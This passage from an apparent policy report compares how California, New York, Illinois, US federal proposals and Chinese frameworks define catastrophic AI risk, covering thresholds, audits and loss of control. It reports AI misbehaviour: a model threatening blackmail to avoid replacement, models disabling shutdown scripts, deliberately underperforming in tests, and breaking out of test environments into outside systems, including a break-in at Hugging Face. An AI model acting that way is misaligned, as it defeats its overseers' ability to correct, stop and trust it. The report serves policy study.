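| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Critical harm | Mass casualties or, except for CBRN weapons, at least $500 million in damage | Yes, for a series of cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | Yes, within one scheme or course of conduct | Any that a model conducts or assists |
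| SB 53, September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | No | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | No rule against it | No separate entry; covered as crimes without meaningful human intervention |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | No | Same as SB 53 |
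| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | No | Same as SB 53 |

Merging the July list of dangerous capabilities into the definition changed what the law covers. The list had included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The drafters dropped "assist" and made cyberattacks subject to the condition about human oversight. They also cut "scheme, or course of conduct", leaving only the single incident, and replaced a general reference to serious or violent felonies with murder and assault.

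Over the same two months, the threshold fell from 100 people to 50, which makes the law broader. The committee's September analysis lists more than a dozen amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but the lower threshold isn't among them, and the analysis doesn't explain it. The drafters may have traded a lower threshold for narrower wording elsewhere, but that is a guess. At least for cyber risk, removing the word "assist" matters far more than lowering the threshold.

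### The committee's reasons for the list

The committee's justification is that each kind of conduct used to require expert knowledge. This works well for weapons and reasonably well for cyberattacks. It doesn't work for evading control, because there the model isn't helping novices do something that experts used to do. The analysis also gives models that write malware as an example of the cyber risk, although the final wording doesn't cover writing malware for a human attacker.

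The evidence in the analysis is also uneven. For biological weapons, it describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. For chemical weapons, it cites a 2022 experiment in which a drug-design system, altered to reward toxicity, generated 40,000 potential chemical agents in six hours. That system was a specialised tool, but SB 53 covers only general-purpose models above the computing threshold. The analysis has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons, though both are in the definition.

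For loss of control, the committee relies mostly on how models behaved in experiments. In one, an Anthropic model threatened to blackmail an engineer after learning it would soon be replaced. The committee acknowledges that experts disagree considerably about this risk and that the body of evidence is small but growing.

In its analysis, the committee gives more space to propaganda and persuasion than to cyberattacks, but the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, and the committee doesn't mention the omission.

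### New York replaces its own definition

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California settled its wording. The bill text, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), uses SB 1047's term, "critical harm", and lists two ways it can happen. The first is through a CBRN weapon. The second is through a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a human did it, including helping with someone else's crime. The second covers far more crimes than California's four. Evading control isn't listed separately, but developers had to describe how they would test for it.

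The text was stricter than California's in other ways. It banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But it was more lenient on misuse. If a person used a model to do harm, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the misuse.

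Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected in her memorandum that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On the day she signed, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million, the amounts in the later amendment.

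The New York State Senate's amendment, *S. 8828*, repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a version of California's law. Its definition of catastrophic risk is the same as California's, down to the phrase "theft by false pretense", and so are its exclusions. The amendment also removes the original ban on deploying unreasonably risky models.

New York's legislature copied some of SB 53's findings along with its definition. Its version of the finding about catastrophic risks stops just before the examples that go back to the International AI Safety Report, so it omits the text that shows where some of the definition's subjects came from.

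New York added some requirements of its own. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and must describe their safety practices "in detail". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will pay for it.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's SB 315 has the same definition, exclusions and categories of incident. The available text, from the Illinois General Assembly, is the version the Senate passed, but it probably matches the final law because LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists only Senate amendments. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

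Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to commission an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, must employ or contract with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and gets access to the unredacted documents. The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

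California had already considered requiring audits twice. SB 1047 would have required them annually from 2026. In July 2025, the committee proposed adding audits from 2030 to SB 53, but the legislature dropped them by September. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for audits in the earlier laws too.

An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor doesn't judge whether the framework is good or the model is safe. The audit also doesn't widen the list of dangers, so the auditor has no reason under this law to object if a company's framework ignores cyberattacks directed by humans, which the definition doesn't cover.

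Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that, with three matching laws, the states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". That is a fair description of the practical effect, since a large developer is unlikely to avoid all three states. Some federal bills use the same numbers. New York had chosen 100 but gave it up to match California, so the matching laws don't show that three legislatures separately concluded that 50 was the right number.

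### The dispute over high thresholds and a closed list

One argument for a high threshold is that it keeps a demanding law focused on disasters that ordinary law handles badly. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic the way it could compensate a customer whose files its model deleted. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it focused on the largest companies and wrote into law what they were already doing. Anthropic also gave a commercial reason in its letter: without the law, competitors might gain an advantage by disclosing less.

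A closed list also lets developers know which risks to look for. SB 1047's entry for other grave harms could have covered almost anything severe enough, so developers would have had to guess what a court might later include. Hochul's complaint about specificity concerned the RAISE Act's obligations in general, but the same reasoning applies to a list of harms.

Critics can reply that the thresholds are less precise than they look, because no test can show before release that a model might contribute to 60 deaths but not to 40. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon capable of killing 50 people could probably help make one capable of killing thousands, so for weapons, a threshold of 50 hardly differs from one of 100. The threshold matters more after an event, when people can count the victims.

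Business groups objected to other parts of SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote that "small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky models", and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's revenue. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a focus on the largest models could create a false sense of security. The legislature kept the computing threshold anyway and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A small company could therefore avoid most of the duties even if its model created the danger the definition describes.

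The business groups also called the whistleblower standard of "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective. The standard does require some judgment, but an employee can't wait for a precise forecast before raising a concern.

The high threshold is easier to defend for risk assessment than for incident reporting. A company assessing a model before release can sensibly concentrate on the worst outcomes. But regulators learn how disasters start largely from events in which nobody died, and the legislature removed most of those from the reporting duty. The July draft would have covered any theft of a model's weights and any deception that subverted a developer's controls outside a test. If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 hurts nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer in the way the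 statute describes.

### The first year in California

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the clearest sign of its influence so far is in companies' documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to satisfy the law, borrows California's threshold but leaves out serious injuries. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 500 would therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

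There is much less public evidence about incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish reports on them, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower complaints. These reports will combine and anonymise the information, and the underlying documents are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders may therefore learn how many incidents there were but not which company's model was involved.

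The summaries of risks from internal use are also confidential. The July draft would have made companies publish those assessments. Keeping the summaries secret protects details that an attacker could use, but it also means the public has to rely on the office to judge them well. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly's Appropriations Committee expected before the law passed that the office's work would cost perhaps a few million dollars a year, depending on staffing.

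California's Department of Technology must also recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law applies to. This review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", and nobody else has a duty to reconsider which dangers the law covers. In New York and Illinois, the agencies in charge can recommend changes to any part of their laws, including the dangers covered, in annual reports that begin in 2028 and 2029.

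## Federal proposals and pledges in the United States

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law like those in California, New York and Illinois. The federal lists of risks appear in plans, a voluntary accord and bills that haven't become law. Almost all of them include weapons and cyberattacks. Loss of control was missing from the administration's main lists in 2025 but is in most of the 2026 proposals. None of the lists includes harmful manipulation, except as something that foreign AI systems might do.

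### The 2025 plans

The White House set out its policy in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan warns that the most powerful models may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The usual CBRN group does not include explosives.

Loss of control isn't on that list. A separate part of the plan proposes research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, because the armed forces can't easily rely on a model whose behaviour they can't predict. This research might well help people keep control of advanced models, but the plan doesn't call for federal testers to check whether a model could escape that control.

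Those testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department and replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list is open-ended, but the word "demonstrable" probably made loss of control harder to include, because in mid-2025 the evidence for it came mostly from experiments. The case for leaving it out is much weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems.

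CAISI's remit also includes "malign foreign influence" through AI systems made by America's adversaries. The Action Plan directed NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation from its voluntary guidance on AI risk. The federal list of concerns therefore includes a Chinese model that nudges American users towards Beijing's views, but not an American model with the same persuasive skill.

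The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. It had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't see which risks the tests were meant to cover.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page safety accord. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

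The accord is mainly about controls and audits. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it asks companies for four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
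3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

Only the first layer mentions particular risks: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Lutnick gave CAISI these three subjects in the same order. The drafters may have copied them, though three common subjects are weak evidence of that. Neither list includes nuclear or radiological weapons.

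The accord comes closest to addressing loss of control where it asks companies to monitor alignment and to ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. The second request covers the kind of incident that companies had just reported. Anthropic had described four cases of its models entering outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. But such intrusions are only one way a model could escape control. Companies would have to rely on monitoring alignment to catch a model that hid its abilities from testers or resisted retraining.

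The 2023 White House commitments had a longer list, including models copying themselves and societal risks such as bias. Published accounts of the 2026 accord mention neither. The 2023 commitments included both internal and external testing but had no equivalent of the board committee.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump, who continued to oppose federal legislation, called it "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Developers do face some pressure to follow through. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

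Outside audits could matter more than the short list of risks. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the companies already had many of these protections, but that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed an internal OpenAI mechanism meant to keep it off the web. An auditor might have found the weakness first, but only if asked to examine that mechanism.

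### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has also been lobbying lawmakers with a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release only if the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

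The numbers match California's, and Politico noted that the language mirrors the state's laws. The weapons entry looks narrower, since California covers all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but "biological weapon" may be a reporter's shorthand for the full clause. If the entry does cover only biological weapons, the government couldn't use this law to stop a model that helps people make nerve gas.

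Blocking a model would take several steps. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the company and its models. The company could pay them, provided this didn't compromise their independence. An evaluator who found one of the listed dangers would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

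TechSpot mocked the thresholds by saying that causing $999 million in damage and killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* (2026), asked whether the bill would be enough to keep a model from going out of control.

One reasonable objection to Anthropic's draft is that it uses California's numbers for a different purpose. SB 53 uses them to define which risks a company has to study and report on, while the draft would use them to determine which models the government may stop. The Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that an unreleased model could hurt more than 50 people, which no test can measure directly.

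There is still a decent case for making a ban hard to obtain. Blocking a release can cost a company billions of dollars, and an administration could use the power to punish a developer it dislikes. Requiring evidence and a judge protects against that. But the draft would prevent any other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The choice of threshold therefore matters much more, because no other agency could step in if a model fell just short of it.

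Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft reflects a policy framework that the company has promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that the government be able to block risky training as well as releases, and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period is aimed at automated AI research, which neither the October draft nor the EU code lists separately.

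### A hazard scale without a casualty count

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which names no author, circulated in November. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards for each level. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

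The plan draws on how the United States classifies nuclear facilities and disease laboratories. Scientists handle the Ebola virus in the most secure type of laboratory because of what the virus can do and how few treatments exist, and nobody first has to prove that a particular leak would kill 50 people. If AI hazard levels worked the same way, officials could act on what a model can do without forecasting a death toll.

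The comparison suits weapons and cyberattacks better than loss of control, because AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and, unlike a virus, could change their behaviour in response. The plan would partly address this by placing federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to the models, to review safeguards while developers build each system. They would see more than someone who tests only the finished model, but could still miss a tendency that the model doesn't show.

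Manipulation isn't on the proposed scale. The plan also limits the examiners to national security and rules out "content moderation or business decisions". Those limits might still cover some cases of manipulation, such as a foreign government using a model to deceive an American general, but they would make it hard to add a broader entry on persuasion later.

### Bills in Congress

Loss of control appeared in a Senate bill before the incidents of summer 2026. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes its inclusion in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. The bill's list of incidents also includes weaponisation by America's adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. California's legislature had just dropped jobs from the sentence it borrowed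 from the international report, so the Senate bill was broader on this point.

Apollo Research says policymakers still lack a shared, practical understanding of "loss of control." The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, applies the term when a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which could mean an ordinary software fault or a model that resists shutdown.

The incidents made senators more eager to act, but they couldn't agree on a bill. In mid-September, negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care generally requires reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, so it could cover dangers that aren't on any list. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, possibly including the definition of catastrophic risk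 that the three states now share. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Two senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a member objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, failed to advance the AI Emergency Button Act this way (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Later, on the day of the White House accord, the Democrat Mark Warner tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory, but the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Because a single objection is enough to block a bill, neither defeat shows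 how a majority would have voted.

Some companies wanted binding rules too. Earlier in September, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, including independent assessment and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

By early December there were three serious bills, which Hashim and colleagues compare:

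| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | License advanced models, which would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

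All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. California's definition would therefore remain in force alongside whatever the federal regulator decided.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and it goes furthest on automated AI research. It would allow CAISI to require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but the drawback is that most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

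### Which risks recur

The lists differ most on loss of control:

| Document | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's remit, June 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | Not named | Only foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | CBRN and explosives | Yes | A research topic, not a listed risk | Only foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
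| White House accord, September 2026 | Biological and chemical | Yes | Alignment and unintended hacking | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Biological, as reported | Yes | Evading the developer's controls | No |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, November 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | No |

Offensive cyber capability is the most consistent entry. Biological weapons are also on every list, at least as part of a wider category, but nuclear and radiological weapons are on only some. This may be partly because CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, and much of what a tester would need to know about nuclear weapons is secret.

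The incidents of 2026 probably helped move loss of control from a research topic to a risk listed in policy documents. When 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus in November, they cited the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's similar cases in their announcement and named "loss of control over advanced systems" alongside catastrophic misuse and threats to national security (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

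Manipulation has had no comparable revival in US federal policy. Four of the accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) must still assess their models for it because they signed the safety chapter of the EU code. Meta signed the accord but not the code, so it has not promised either the US government or the EU that it will do so.

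## The risks listed in Chinese governance frameworks

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, lists 26 risks, while American federal documents list a handful. Four of the 26 overlap with the standard list. The others include threats to ideology, cuts in the supply of chips, and changing attitudes to work and having children. The standards body TC260 gave more space to loss of control in the 2025 and 2026 versions.

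### Who issues the documents

TC260 has published a version of the framework every September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC's announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes the framework as a "technical document". A company that ignores the framework breaks no law unless a regulation or mandatory standard contains the same requirement. Geopolitechs argues that the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence over AI without rushing out new binding rules.

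English-language coverage can obscure who published the framework. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", while the official announcement in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names TC260 as the publisher. Companies also help write the committee's guidance, as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Ant Group did with its January 2026 draft guide to AI application safety.

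Research institutes and industry groups also publish documents, but these don't commit the state to anything. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, tests models. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute, and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance collects companies' pledges. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the association China's "self-described counterpart" to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States.

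### The 26 risks of version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides its 26 risks evenly between flaws in the technology and harm from the way people use it:

| Class | Group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Decisions nobody can explain, bias, invented facts |
| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection, poisoned training data, leaks |
| Inherent | AI systems | Hidden backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure, disrupted supply chains |
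| Application | Cyberspace | False or illegal content, leaks of work secrets, cyberattacks |
| Application | Real world | Failures in finance, energy and transport; crime; nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles |
| Application | Cognitive | "Information cocoons", cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethical | Discrimination, disruption of the social order, AI seizing control from humans |

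TC260 lists uncontrollable AI last, as an ethical risk. Just before it is the risk that AI will unsettle society by changing "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". The entry on content includes "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated material could threaten. In the entry on supply chains, TC260 accuses "certain countries" of using export restrictions to disrupt the AI industry, almost certainly referring to American limits on chip sales.

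The entry on cognitive warfare covers fake news, social media bots and interference in other countries' affairs. It overlaps with harmful manipulation, but it is also about protecting a state's sovereignty and social system.

Version 1.0 also applies to AI of every kind, including self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, whereas the EU code's list and the American state laws apply only to the most capable general-purpose models. The framework comes closest to singling out frontier models when it proposes registering systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". TC260 gives no number for this threshold and would also register systems used in certain industries, whatever their size.

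### Phrases from an American executive order

The weapons entry in version 1.0 closely follows President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which came out 11 months earlier:

| Subject | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Version 1.0, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Helping "non-experts" to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons | Helping "non-experts" to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
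| Cyber | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation against a wide range of potential targets" | Attacks on "a wide range of potential targets" through "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |
| Control | Evading it through "deception or obfuscation" | Acquiring resources, self-replicating, becoming self-aware and trying to "seize control from humans" |

The best evidence of borrowing is where the framework mentions cyber weapons. TC260 had already included an entry on cyberattacks in the cyberspace group, but it mentioned cyber weapons again immediately after nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the US executive order also puts them. Even if a translator who knew the executive order reused its English, that wouldn't explain why the framework covers the subject twice.

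TC260 copied only part of the order. It left out radiological weapons, added missiles, and used none of the order's wording to describe AI escaping control. A model that helped someone build a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, would fall under California's definition of catastrophic risk but not clearly under the Chinese entry. A model that helped someone design a missile would fall under the Chinese entry but not clearly under California's definition.

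The entry's title uses the export-control term "dual-use items and technologies". Export rules commonly cover missiles because missiles can deliver the other weapons, which is probably why TC260 grouped them all together.

### What version 2.0 added

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European office that follows Chinese standards, identifies two main changes in the September 2025 version. TC260 added a third class of risk, called "derivative" risks, which are the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. (Geopolitechs says version 1.0 also had this class, but the text of 1.0 has only two classes.) TC260 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. California instead counts the people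 an incident could kill or injure.

The new version explains how the weapons risk could arise. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes TC260 as saying that training data may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also have retrieval tools, which look up documents while answering a question. Extremists or terrorists could use both to learn how to make and use such weapons.

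The remedy is weaker than the explanation. Sheehan and Singer cite an instruction to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, but version 1.0 already included nearly the same instruction. Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a retrieval tool from later finding a document that contains such data.

TC260 made more changes on loss of control. Version 1.0 listed uncontrollable AI as a risk, but its closest countermeasure was emergency controls for AI in important sectors. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. A new appendix requires humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and the countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to Jiang, TC260 also warned that AI might make sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence.

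Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, whose weights anyone can download. A flaw in such a model can spread to every product that developers build on it, and criminals can retrain it into a "malicious model". TC260 only called for better assessment of how flaws spread, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

### Different meanings of "loss of control"

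The weapons entry in version 2.0 concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This kind of loss of control can happen even when the AI does exactly what its user wants. A chatbot that teaches a terrorist to make nerve gas would fit this entry, but the EU code would class it as a CBRN risk. TC260's concern is partly about states, because it says the spread of this knowledge would undermine "existing control regimes".

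"Loss of control" has another meaning in version 1.0, where TC260 warns that improper use or outside attacks could cause people to lose control of AI used in finance, energy or transport. A hacked self-driving car would be an example. Only the separate entry on AI seizing control from humans is close to the meaning in the EU code.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition in Chinese literature of 失控, the usual word for loss of control, as it applies to AI. It distinguishes between a machine failing to follow rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to operate and manage the machine. An agent that deletes a database against instructions fits the first sense, while the EU definition is closer to the second. Counting how often "loss of control" appears in Chinese documents therefore exaggerates how much they share with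 Western ones.

### Version 3.0

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve themselves at an accelerating pace. It also asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can predict and control. Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI, gave a similar warning in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference.

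Version 3.0 also brings loss of control closer to the present. In 1.0 it was an ethical risk for the future. In 3.0, TC260 still mentions AI escaping human control as a derivative risk, but it also lists unexpected behaviour as a flaw in today's models. The examples, which it attributes to industry reports, include:

- models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts so they could keep working
- models that noticed they were in a test and deliberately did worse
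- models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores

The last example closely resembles what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face two months earlier, although TC260 names no company. The first example shows the weakness of the "one-click control" in version 2.0, an off switch that is little use if the model can disable it.

Cybersecurity now has its own group of three entries. The first covers people with little skill carrying out complex attacks by instructing a model in ordinary language, the second covers defences falling behind, and the third covers agents that attack a system without being told to while pursuing a legitimate task. California's definition covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so it leaves out much of the first entry.

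TC260 now treats open and closed models more evenly. It repeats that people can remove an open model's safeguards and adds that developers can't update every copy. But it also criticises closed models, because a single company designs their safeguards and outsiders can't easily check them. This suits China, whose leading developers publish their models' weights. Moonshot AI, for example, released the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 that summer.

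The opening principles in version 3.0 of TC260's framework list "human survival and development" among the interests to protect, alongside national security and the public interest. Version 1.0 didn't include it, but Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, had already explained the loss-of-control principle in 2.0 as a guard against threats to human survival, as Jiang reported. The first priority in 3.0 is still to promote innovation. The principles also call for research into shared norms on "catastrophic risks", but set no harm threshold for them.

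Much of the testing needed to support these principles is still undeveloped. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says that China still lacks routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Another expert says the intended system would combine companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

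### The Shanghai framework and company pledges

The Chinese document closest to the standard list comes from outside the regulator. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Like Western company frameworks, it is for developers of general-purpose models and concentrates on severe risks. The laboratory tested models in seven areas for a companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025):

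| Standard list | TC260's version 1.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Biological and chemical risks |
| Offensive cyber capability | Cyberattacks and cyber weapons | Cyber offence |
| Loss of control | AI acquiring resources, replicating and seizing control | Uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, collusion between models |
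| Harmful manipulation | Cognitive warfare | Persuasion and manipulation |

The laboratory used two thresholds. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release, while crossing a "red line" means suspending development or deployment. Researchers set these lines by considering where a developer will deploy the model, who or what could cause harm, and which capabilities would make the harm possible.

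No model crossed a red line in 2025, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. An updated report, version 1.5, followed in 2026 with harder cyber tests and covered five areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion.

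The 2025 results are now out of date. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in August 2026 that the risk indices on Concordia's monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May, it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not.

Concordia AI is also one of the main English-language sources on Chinese AI safety policy, and it writes a lot about frontier risks partly because it works on them. But other Chinese testers have also begun to test for these risks. In February 2026, CAICT added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and "misuse in dangerous domains" to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The benchmark originally covered content safety, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications.

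Chinese companies' pledges are less specific. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, red-team their models and protect data. The pledge has no equivalent of the EU's four specified risks, so each company can choose which dangers to test for. Zhipu AI had also signed the Seoul commitments.

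The industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reported a newer industry pledge, from July 2026, on how AI agents protect personal information. Individual companies have done more on frontier risks. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in autumn 2026 that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for cyber offence.

### Binding rules and draft laws

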